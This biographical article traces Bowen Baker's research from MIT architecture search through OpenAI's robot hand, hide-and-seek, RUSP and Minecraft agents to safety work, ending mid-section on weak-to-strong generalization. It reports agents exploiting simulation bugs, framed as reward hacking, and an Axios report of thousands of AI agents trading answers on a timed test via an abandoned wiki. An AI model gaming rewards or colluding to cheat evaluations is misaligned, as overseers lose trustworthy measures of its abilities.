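# Bowen Baker's career: from the MIT Media Lab to AI safety research at OpenAI

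## Education at MIT and automated design of neural networks

Bowen Baker is a machine learning researcher who has worked mostly at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Baker studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began AI research in Ramesh Raskar's group at the MIT Media Lab, and joined OpenAI in 2017. Baker first worked there on robotics and on agents that learn by competing with one another, and later on agents that play the video game Minecraft. Baker then moved to AI safety, mainly studying whether people can monitor the written reasoning of AI models. The bibliography page *Bowen Baker* lists at least 18 papers between 2017 and 2026.

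### Student years

The main record of the MIT years is Baker's own website, which is undated and has no news after around 2020. Baker lists a bachelor's degree there in electrical engineering and computer science and in physics, followed by a Master of Engineering (M.Eng.) in electrical engineering and computer science with a focus on AI. The earliest publication on the site is a 2014 paper in *Nano Letters* on electron-beam lithography, which draws very small patterns by exposing a coating to a beam of electrons. Vitor Manfrinato, Karl Berggren and ten co-authors, including Baker, measured how far the beam's energy spreads inside the coating, because that spread limits how fine a pattern can be.

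In late 2013 Baker co-founded the MIT Robotics Team, a student club, and then led its software group for two years. The club formed to enter a NASA rover contest and, by its own account, finished second on its first attempt. Baker also spent two summers as a data science intern. At AgilOne in 2014 he worked on a system for checking customer data before machine learning models ran on it, and at Quora in 2015 he worked on finding and fixing misused topic labels.

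Baker next worked on machine vision and algorithms for tracking repetitions at Perch, a start-up building a 3D camera system to track people lifting weights. Olivia Vanni, writing for BostInno, named him as one of five co-founders, all former MIT varsity athletes. Perch still exists but now names only Jacob Rothman and Jordan Lucier as co-founders.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

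A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer, then passes the results on. To train a network to recognise images, a programmer feeds it labelled examples, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. The programmer also holds some labelled images back from training, and the network's validation accuracy is the share of these that it classifies correctly.

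Training a neural network sets its weights but not its architecture, which is the number, type and order of its layers. In a convolutional neural network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, convolution layers slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns, pooling layers shrink the image, and fully connected layers combine what remains into a decision. Each type of layer has its own settings, such as the size and number of filters, and there are far too many possible combinations to try them all.

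In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward along with a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. The agent is not told which action was right, so it must learn by trial and error. The reward often arrives only after a long series of actions, so the algorithm must also work out which of them contributed to it.

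### MetaQNN

By 2016 Baker was working in Raskar's Camera Culture group with Otkrist Gupta and Nikhil Naik. The group treated the design of a neural network as a reinforcement learning problem. Gupta took up the project after frustrating hours designing and testing models by hand, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017). Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2016) called the resulting system MetaQNN in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning*, which they published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017.

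The agent in MetaQNN builds a network one layer at a time. At each step, it chooses a convolution layer with 64, 128, 256 or 512 filters of one of three sizes, a pooling layer of one of three types, a fully connected layer, or a final layer that ends the design. The group added rules to keep the choices manageable. For example, a network may not have two pooling layers in a row or more than two fully connected layers. Once the agent ends a design, the system trains that network for 20 epochs and uses its validation accuracy as the reward.

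The state describes only the latest layer, its depth in the network, and roughly how much the image has shrunk by that point. The group justified this by assuming that a layer that works well in one network should also work well in another. Baker later called it odd that the agent could learn this way, and suggested that depth and image size might carry enough partial information about the earlier layers.

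The learning rule is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. For every state *s* and action *u* the agent stores a number, *Q*(*s*, *u*), its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action and then makes the best available choices. After a step that brings reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the estimate changes as follows:

*Q*(*s*, *u*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *u*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *u′*)]

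The maximum is taken over all actions *u′* available in *s′*. The learning rate α, which the group set to 0.01, determines how much weight new information gets relative to old. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The group set it to 1, so later rewards count in full. Every Q-value starts at 0.5.

Suppose the agent picks a convolution layer, then a pooling layer, then ends the design, and the trained network reaches an accuracy of 0.80. The update starts with the last decision and works backwards. The value of stopping after the pooling layer becomes 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.503. Adding the pooling layer earns no direct reward, so its target is the best value now available in the next state, 0.503. Its own value therefore rises only slightly, to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.503 = 0.50003. Had the accuracy been 0.30, the value of stopping would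 have dropped to 0.498, but the value of adding the pooling layer would have stayed at 0.5, because other choices after it would still have a value of 0.5. A bad ending therefore does not lower the value of the layers before it as long as some other ending remains promising.

The steps are so small that it takes about 69 updates towards the same accuracy to close half the gap between an estimate and its target, so each result has to be used many times. MetaQNN does this through experience replay. It stores every network it has trained together with its accuracy, and after each new network it draws 100 stored ones at random and repeats the updates for each. Replay takes almost no computation, while each new network has to be trained on a graphics processor (GPU).

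The agent must also try designs that do not yet look good, so it follows the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. The group first trained 1,500 different networks with ε at 1, which makes every choice random. They then lowered ε to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, training 100 networks at each of the first three steps and 150 at each of the last six, for a total of 2,700 networks. On ten GPUs, the process took eight to ten days for each set of images, or up to 100 GPU-days.

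The agent learned to design better networks. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the average accuracy of its designs rose from 52.25% during the random phase to 88.02% at the end. The best networks from ten separate runs on a tenth of the data performed similarly, so the result did not depend on a lucky start. The agent often opened a network with a layer of one-pixel filters, which recombine the colour channels of each pixel. The group noted that this resembles a conversion between colour formats that human designers had used before.

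The group then trained the ten best designs for much longer and compared them with hand-designed networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the top MetaQNN network misclassified 6.92% of the test images, compared with 7.25% for the best hand-designed network built from the same simple layers. Baker and colleagues write that a combination of their five best networks also outperformed all similar designs, but they report that its error on CIFAR-10 was 7.32%, higher than the 7.25% of the best hand-designed network. The combination did have a lower error than similar designs on SVHN (2.06% against 2.35%) and on the handwritten digits of MNIST (0.32% against 0.45%). Networks with more elaborate parts were still more accurate on CIFAR-10. A residual network of 1,001 layers, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, had an error of 4.62%.

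The group's method beat earlier automated methods by a wide margin; the group cites an error of 21.2% on CIFAR-10 for a 2011 system. A more serious rival came at almost the same time from Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google, who also used reinforcement learning to design networks but had far more computing power. MIT Technology Review reported that Google's researchers ran their search on 800 graphics processors, and quoted the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio's view that the approach needed too much computing to be practical yet.

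### Predicting accuracy from partial training

The group next tried to reduce the computation that architecture search requires. Most of the 2,700 networks in a MetaQNN run are mediocre, and an experienced engineer can often tell after a few epochs and stop the training. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017) tried to automate that judgement in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction*. Baker and Gupta contributed equally, and their co-authors were Raskar and Naik, who had moved to Harvard.

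Their method predicts a network's final validation accuracy from its partial learning curve, which records the accuracy after each completed epoch. The inputs are those accuracies, the change from each epoch to the next, the change in that change, the number of layers and weights, and training settings such as the learning rate. The group first fully trained 100 networks, then fitted ordinary regression models to the results, one for each possible length of partial curve. Support vector regression did best, though simple least squares came close.

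They measured the quality of the predictions with R², the share of the variation in final accuracy that a model accounts for. After a quarter of the training, the predictions for MetaQNN networks on CIFAR-10 reached an R² of 0.94. Nearly all of that came from the learning curve, since the layer and weight counts alone gave 0.27. For deep residual networks on another image set, the same counts alone gave 0.84, so how well the architecture alone predicts accuracy depends heavily on which designs are compared. Two earlier methods, which fitted more complicated probabilistic models to learning curves, did clearly worse. In one comparison, on the kind of smooth training schedule that one of them was made for, they scored 0.48 and 0.31, against 0.95 for the new method. The new method took 0.00006 seconds per prediction, while one of the older programs took a minute.

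Because predictions can be wrong, a careless stopping rule could discard the best network of the whole search. The group therefore estimated the typical prediction error, σ, by leaving out each of the 100 training examples in turn and predicting it from the others. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve, they stopped a network only if its probability of failing to beat the best one so far was at least a threshold Δ. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.80, σ is 0.02 and Δ is 0.99. A network with a predicted accuracy of 0.75 is 2.5σ below the best, so its probability of failure is 0.994 and training stops. At a predicted 0.76, the probability is 0.977 and training continues.

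In MetaQNN, a network's accuracy is also the agent's reward. When a network's training is stopped early, its predicted accuracy replaces the real one, so prediction errors could teach the agent to make poor choices. The group checked this by repeating the full CIFAR-10 search with Δ at 0.99. The agent still improved, the best networks reached just under 93% accuracy, on a par with the original search, and the search ran 3.8 times as fast. This figure is more reliable than the paper's headline speedup of up to six times, which comes from simulations, some with looser thresholds, that replayed networks the group had already trained. For Hyperband, an existing method for tuning training settings, the simulated speedup was about twofold.

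*Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey, identifies the need for fully trained examples as the main drawback of this family of methods, because with too few examples the predictions may not carry over to new designs.

### The thesis and a revised result

Baker submitted the M.Eng. thesis, *Towards Practical Neural Network Meta-Modeling* (Baker, 2017), in August 2017 under the supervision of César Hidalgo of the Media Lab. In it, Baker thanked Naik, Gupta and Raskar for the freedom to explore open-ended problems. The thesis covers both papers and describes a flaw in MetaQNN that the original paper did not identify. Deep networks learn more slowly than shallow ones, so a reward based on 20 epochs favours shallow designs, even when a deeper one would perform better after full training.

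Baker returned to the CIFAR-10 search and trained the best network of each depth for 300 epochs. The original winner had nine layers and an accuracy of 84.78% after 20 epochs. The best 15-layer network had only 81.2% at that stage, but it reached 94.7% with full training, an error of 5.3% compared with the published 6.92%. The agent had already found this better network, but the reward had ranked it too low. Baker picked the best network at each depth by hand and had no automatic way to fix the problem. The website gives the revised error as 4.7%, probably by mistake, since the text and the table of the thesis both give 5.3%.

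With the new figure the thesis compares three automated searches on CIFAR-10:

| Search method | Error | Networks trained | Rough cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQNN, revised | 5.3% | 2,700 | 100 |
| Large Scale Evolution (Google) | 5.4% | not given | 2,600 |
| Neural Architecture Search (Zoph and Le) | 3.65% | 12,800 | 10,000 |

Baker stressed that the computing figures are only good for comparing orders of magnitude. Even so, MetaQNN came within two percentage points of Zoph and Le's result with about a hundredth of the computing. The comparison somewhat favors MetaQNN, because its 5.3% result depends on the extra sorting by depth. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department gave the thesis second place in its Charles and Jennifer Johnson award for M.Eng. theses in computer science, according to Baker's website.

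These scores are now dated, and Baker already warned in his thesis that the benchmarks had moved on since December 2016. Architecture search has grown into a large field, and the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) draws on a thousand papers. It lists Baker's predictor among the methods that combine a description of a network with its partial learning curve, and notes that learning-curve prediction can also speed up other search algorithms.

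## Robotics and multi-agent research at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

After submitting the MIT thesis in August 2017, Baker joined OpenAI's robotics team as an intern and became a full-time research scientist there late that year. Baker's website lists an interest in "environments that allow for unbounded learning" and in agents that can cope with conditions they never met in training. The robotics agents faced such conditions when they moved from simulation to a real machine. After about a year, Baker transferred to OpenAI's multi-agent team to work with researcher Igor Mordatch on more open-ended learning.

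### The robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a humanoid robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial model with five fingers and 24 joints. The block started on the palm, and a computer set a target orientation. Each time the hand turned the block to within about 23 degrees of the target, the computer set a new one, until the hand dropped the block.

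At each step, the reward is the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, in radians. A movement that cuts the angle from 1.0 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1, and undoing it gives a reward of -0.1. Reaching the target adds 5, and dropping the block subtracts 20.

Reinforcement learning needs millions of samples, far more than a real hand can supply, so the team trained the policy entirely in simulation. But the simulation was a rough copy of the hand. For example, it moved the joints directly, while the real hand pulls them with tendons. A policy trained in a single simulation tends to rely on that simulation's errors and fail on the real machine.

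The team's solution was domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different simulations. For each attempt, the program multiplied the masses of the hand's parts and the block by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and surface friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. It also changed gravity slightly, delayed some of the policy's commands, and nudged the block with small random forces. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to each simulation during the attempt. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, its memory held enough information to tell, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

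The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Baker also used in the two later projects described below. MetaQNN had stored a value for every state and action, but a hand can be in too many positions for that, so PPO adjusts a neural network that chooses the actions directly. It looks for changes to the network that increase the average of this quantity:

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*)

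Here *A*, the advantage, is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average action in that state. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually about 0.2. If an action has an advantage of 1 and an update makes it 1.5 times as likely, the formula's value is capped at 1.2. Raising the probability further using the same batch of experience doesn't increase that value, which keeps each update small.

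The team ran the simulations on 6,144 processor cores, which produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Learning the task without randomisation took about three years of experience, or an hour and a half of real time. With full randomisation it took about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours.

The extra training paid off on the real hand. The team counted how many targets in a row the hand reached, stopping at 50, and ran ten trials for each policy:

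| Training | How the system tracked the block | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | Markers | 13 | 1 to 50 |
| Full randomisation | Cameras | 11.5 | 1 to 46 |
| No randomised physics | Markers | 2 | 1 to 7 |
| No randomisation | Markers | 0 | 0 to 6 |

Ten trials are few and the results vary widely, but the gap between full and no randomisation is too large to be due to chance. Even with full randomisation, the same marker-based policy did better in simulation, where its median was 50. With one wrist joint locked, the median on the real hand rose to 28.5. An eight-sided prism was harder than the block, with a median of 5, and the hand never managed more than a few rotations of a ball. The hand broke often, and repairs sometimes changed how it behaved, which makes results from different dates harder to compare.

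The paper lists its 16 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show what each person contributed. Baker mentions working on "state estimation from vision" at OpenAI, and the paper's section on the cameras has the same title. That part of the system used a convolutional network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three camera images. The team trained the network only on computer-generated pictures with random lighting, textures and camera positions. On real photographs its average error was 5 degrees and 9 millimetres, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3 millimetres on generated pictures.

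Roboticists still use the technique. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), a paper on robot hands that learn from human demonstrations, randomises friction and other properties. It runs 16,384 simulated environments on a single GPU.

### The rules of hide-and-seek

The robot hand always practised the same kind of task, which the researchers had chosen. In Baker's next project, agents set tasks for one another by competing. Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider, Todor Markov, Yi Wu, Glenn Powell, Bob McGrew and Mordatch described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). McGrew and Powell had also worked on the robot hand. Baker is the paper's first author. He was one of three researchers who designed and guided the project, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

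The game takes place in a simulated square arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An agent can move around, grab and drag objects, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Each game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 steps, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward.

After that, every hider receives +1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the seekers see a hider for 44 of the remaining 144 steps, each hider ends the game with 100 − 44 = 56 points and each seeker with −56. Because the reward goes to the whole team, a hider gains nothing by hiding well if a seeker can see a teammate. The only other rule is a penalty for straying too far outside the arena. Agents earn nothing directly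 for touching a box or climbing a ramp.

Each agent acts on its own observations and memory, and receives no information about objects outside its line of sight. The team trained the agents through self-play, in which a learning system plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Each time one side finds a winning strategy, the other side's old behaviour stops earning rewards, and that side has a new problem to solve. Researchers at DeepMind had recently named such a self-generated series of tasks an autocurriculum.

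### Six phases of strategy

The agents went through six phases. The number of games in the table is the running total when each phase began, as Quanta Magazine reported it:

| Phase | Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 2 | 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in |
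| 4 | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5 | Almost 390 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the fort |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can use them |

The researchers had expected forts, and after the fourth phase they thought the agents would probably find no new strategies. The agents played about 280 million more games before the seekers discovered what the team called box surfing. Boxes were too high to climb from the floor, so a seeker dragged one next to a locked ramp, walked up the ramp and stepped across. The simulation allowed an agent to move a box while standing on it, so the seeker could ride it around the arena, look over the walls and drop into the fort. Baker told Thor Benson of the news site Inverse that box surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise.

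The agents also discovered ways to exploit plain errors in the simulation. Some hiders left the arena, so the researchers added the penalty for straying. Hiders also learned that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and disappear, leaving the seekers with nothing to climb. Wu told Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) that such systems always have flaws and that nobody can know them in advance. The team found the ramp flaw by watching the agents play, then tried to correct the physics. Baker later studied the same kind of behaviour in language models under the name reward hacking.

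### Comparison with intrinsic motivation

Like competition, intrinsic motivation is a way to get agents to explore without detailed goals. It rewards an agent for novelty itself. The team tested a version that counts how often an agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching rarely visited ones. The result depends on what counts as a state. In one test, the state contained only the positions of the boxes, so the agent earned rewards for moving boxes to new places. In another, it contained everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

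The agents rewarded for novelty pushed objects around without obvious purpose, and interacted with them less meaningfully as the state grew more complex. OpenAI concluded that competition would be the better way to produce skills that matter to people as simulated worlds grow. The evidence was mainly visual and came from one form of intrinsic motivation in one environment. The comparison also somewhat favoured competition, because the hide-and-seek agents were rewarded for a recognisably human activity and the others were not.

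### Transfer tests

The researchers also wanted a numerical measure of what the agents had learned. Reward is a poor measure in self-play because opposing teams that improve at the same rate can keep earning the same rewards. A chess-style rating system can show that agents are beating their older versions, but not whether they have learned a new skill or improved an old one.

The team therefore trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks: counting objects, locking a box and returning, locking several boxes in sequence, arranging boxes according to a blueprint, and building a shelter. They compared these agents with agents trained through intrinsic motivation and agents starting from scratch. If the hide-and-seek agents had learned general skills from the game, they should have learned the new tasks much faster than the others.

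According to Synced, agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than the others on three of the five tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that even on those three, the training did not drastically improve final performance or learning speed. Agents that could place boxes precisely to build a fort could not quickly apply that skill to other tasks. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned skills in a way too closely tied to the original game, and hoped that more varied environments would help.

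### The role of computing power and design

The behaviour required a great deal of computing. Synced reported that training to the final phase took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs. Baker told Benson that it took up to five days, with about 4,000 games running at once. Even over five days, 458 million games works out to more than 1,000 per second. When the team used much smaller batches of experience for each update, the agents never reached the fourth phase in the number of games allowed.

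*Ready or Not*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the method could only be used in simulation because it needed some 480 million games, and a physical robot would wear out after thousands. The robot hand is a partial counterexample, because it learned in simulation and then worked in reality. But that took careful randomisation for one object and one task, and the hide-and-seek team never moved its agents out of the simulation.

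The researchers accepted the need for scale and saw it as a reason for optimism. Baker told Synced that if the process could scale up to a much more complex environment, it might produce agents able to "solve real tasks for us". He told Quanta Magazine that games with hundreds or thousands of agents would be difficult because they would need much more computing power.

A related criticism is that the agents' inventiveness owed a lot to the designers of their world, who supplied the ramps, the boxes that fit together into forts, the locks, and the time to prepare. The researchers replied that they had never rewarded the use of any of these, and OpenAI noted that they had not known some of the strategies were possible. That is a fair answer for box surfing but a weaker one for the forts, which the team had expected when it built the arena.

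Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the hide-and-seek work, since agents trained by self-play had already mastered the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Mordatch replied that hide-and-seek gave agents room to grow beyond learning to win. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them animals' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer tests suggest that these agents had mostly adapted to a niche. Baker often compared the agents' progress to evolution, but called them "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

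### Cooperation among selfish agents

Unlike hide-and-seek, where the teams are fixed and one team's gain is always the other's loss, most human interactions require people to decide whom to work with and when. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) looked for a way to train agents for such situations. Baker was the sole author and presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The idea came out of conversations with David Farhi, a colleague at OpenAI.

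The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Baker used, a player receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −2 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 0 |

In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, which earns 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. Two selfish players therefore both defect and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

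Sharing rewards can change this. Suppose each player keeps a share 1 − *w* of its own payoff and receives a share *w* of the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2, while defecting earns 4(1 − *w*) − 2*w* = 4 − 6*w*. Against a defector, cooperating earns −2(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 6*w* − 2, while defecting earns 0. In both cases cooperating is better when *w* is more than one third. At *w* = 0.4, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1.6 against a cooperator and 0.4 instead of 0 against a defector.

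Agents that always share rewards might learn to cooperate with everyone. Baker argued that this would be unsafe, because agents in the real world will meet uncooperative people and machines, and an agent that has only seen cooperation may respond unpredictably. He wanted agents to learn reciprocity, cooperating with those who cooperate and defecting against those who do not.

Baker's method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), draws new weights for every episode. It first divides the agents at random into groups, which may consist of a single agent. It then draws a separate random number between 0 and 1 for the weight each agent gives to each group member's payoff, including its own, and scales each agent's weights to add up to 1. With two players, both are selfish in half of the episodes. In the other half, *w*, the weight an agent gives to the other's payoff, is above one third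 three times out of four. Cooperating in a single round is therefore the better move for any one agent in three episodes out of eight.

Each agent receives its own estimates of these shares, with random noise added, and is told how noisy they are. The amount of noise varies between agents, so one may have a good idea of whether the two share rewards while the other has almost none. An agent that knows less has to rely more on what the other one does.

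After training, Baker tested the agents in the original game, with no sharing and no noise. During training, each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted ten rounds on average. Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant cooperation earns about 20 points in an average game and constant defection only 4. Yet agents that learn together from purely selfish rewards usually end up always defecting, as did the ones Baker trained for comparison.

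The RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other, but not unconditionally. They defected more often against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity appeared faster when the maximum noise was higher. It never appeared when the agents shared rewards equally and were certain of this, which was how most earlier work had set up teams.

Baker then looked for signs of reputation. Two of three agents played at a time while the third watched. In one test, an agent sat out until the last round and then faced an opponent it had only observed. It usually treated that opponent as the opponent had treated others. In a harder test, Baker checked whether an agent would favour a partner with whom it had built a good record. The agents did this only when they had also trained often against their own past versions, and even then far from consistently.

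Two more games tested whether agents could form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each, while an agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams and scored nothing, but RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted for almost the whole game. In Oasis, a physical simulation, three agents can attack one another and have only enough food for two. With RUSP, the same agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, a sign that the other two had joined forces to keep it away from the food. They still earned less than agents that Baker had assigned to fixed teams, so they could have worked together better.

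Baker wrote that RUSP was no "silver bullet" and warned that agents able to choose when to defect could create new safety problems. For instance, two agents playing tit-for-tat can get stuck in retaliation after a single mistake. Baker tested only small groups and left larger ones to future work. Today's language-model agents can interact in far greater numbers, sometimes without anyone planning it. Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

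## Minecraft agents and the move to safety research

The hide-and-seek agents started from random behaviour and needed hundreds of millions of games to learn their strategies. In Baker's next large project, agents began by imitating people. Language models learn from the vast amount of text on the internet, which also holds a vast amount of video. But a video of someone using a computer doesn't show which keys they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained one model to work out the missing key presses and a second to imitate the players.

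They tested the method on Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and craft them into tools and buildings. It has no fixed goal, and its players have posted many hours of video. Baker had co-written a 2021 paper on Minecraft agents with Ingmar Kanitscheider, Joost Huizinga and others, but those agents had shortcuts for actions such as crafting. The VPT agent saw only the picture on the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. These controls make learning by trial and error very hard. To collect one log, a player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would succeed about once in a quintillion (2⁶⁰) attempts.

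### Labelling internet video

The team first hired players through the freelancing site Upwork for $20 an hour. They played a modified version of Minecraft that recorded the screen, every key press and every mouse movement. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from the video alone.

The inverse dynamics model takes in 128 frames at a time, about six seconds of play, and infers each action from the frames before and after it. If the view swings left in the next frame, the player probably just moved the mouse left. On recordings held back from training, the model predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

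The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. Many of the videos showed the player's face in a corner, carried a channel logo or came from a different game mode. Paid workers classified 8,800 still images as clean or unclean, and the team trained a filter on them. About 70,000 hours of clean video remained, roughly 36 times as much as the labelled recordings. The inverse dynamics model then labelled all of this video with the actions it predicted the player had taken.

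Finally, the team trained a policy on the labelled video through behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict what a person would do next. Training minimises this sum over all moments *t* in a video:

−Σ log π(*aₜ* | *o₁*, …, *oₜ*)

Here *aₜ* is the labelled action, *o₁* to *oₜ* are the frames up to that moment, and π is the probability the policy gives the action. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11.

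The policy has a harder task than the inverse dynamics model because it must predict what the player intends to do without later frames, while the inverse dynamics model only has to identify what the player did. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth of the data. This is why labelling the web video first was worthwhile. Paying people to record as much play as the web supplied would have cost millions of dollars, whereas the team estimated that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to get most of its results.

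### Diamond tools

Training the largest policy took about nine days on 720 GPUs. Without further training, it could chop down trees, saw the logs into planks, swim and hunt animals. It occasionally made a crafting table, which players need for most tools, but averaged only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then fine-tuned it on 420 hours of recordings in which paid players built a simple house. After that, it made crafting tables far more often and made wooden and stone tools.

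In the last stage, the team used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned rewards for the items it obtained along the way, including 1/8 for each of the first eight logs, 1 for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for an iron one and 8 for a diamond one.

Reinforcement learning can destroy skills before they become useful. An agent that has seen people smelt iron may lose that ability while it practises chopping wood, because it does not yet have any iron to smelt. The team therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

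ρ KL(π₀, π)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the action probabilities of the new policy π have moved from those of the original policy π₀. Its weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each round of training, reaching about 0.027 after 4,000 rounds. This protected the old skills early on and left the agent free to change later. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

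The starting point also mattered. An agent that began with random behaviour earned almost no reward. One that began with the VPT policy learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace, but not to smelt the iron. The best agent began with a VPT policy that the team had first fine-tuned on about 3,000 hours of internet video showing the opening minutes of a game. The table compares how often it and human players with the same goal obtained three items:

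| Item | Best VPT agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues were the first to report an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe. They describe the agent as human-level at the first two items, though it had far more practice than any person, playing about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or some 27 years without a break. The agent was also rewarded for items on the way to the pickaxe, so it did not have to discover which ones it needed. The team ran each form of training only once because of the cost.

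The agent could not take instructions either. In an early experiment, the team trained a version on video captions so that people could steer it with sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds". It did collect more seeds, but when asked for a wooden pickaxe it often made a stone one if it had the materials. Other researchers later fine-tuned VPT into an agent that follows written instructions much better. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds without practising in the game, using only the recordings of paid players that Baker's team had released.

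Baker, Ilge Akkaya, Peter Zhokhov and Jeff Clune formed the original VPT team and worked on the project for more than a year. Clune held posts at OpenAI and the University of British Columbia (UBC). Huizinga and four others joined later, and all nine authors worked on the project full time for at least six months. The paper does not list who did which tasks, so Baker's and Clune's individual contributions are not known. Zhokhov presented the work at NeurIPS in a format the conference reserved for about 2% of accepted papers, according to UBC Computer Science's *NeurIPS'22* (2022).

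OpenAI described VPT as a step towards agents that can use computers in general, since most software uses the same mouse and keyboard controls. Baker moved to safety research instead.

### The turn to safety

Baker said in January 2026 that the move to safety research had come about three years earlier, which would be around the start of 2023. Baker attributed the move to models improving to the point where the stakes mattered.

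Baker's first major safety paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), came out in December 2023, well before Baker ran a team on monitorability. It came from OpenAI's Superalignment project, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The paper lists Baker among ten primary authors, along with Leo Gao and Adrien Ecoffet, who had also worked on VPT.

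Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the standard way to train chatbots at the time. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But if a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to judge whether the code is safe to run.

Researchers could not test this directly in 2023, because no model was yet so far beyond its supervisors. The team used a stand-in, in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor and a large model takes the place of the system that people can no longer judge. The experiment has three steps:

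1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers. It then labels a new set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do.

The student might copy its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers hoped it would do better, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. The small model would then only have to show it which task to perform, rather than teach it the task.

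The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

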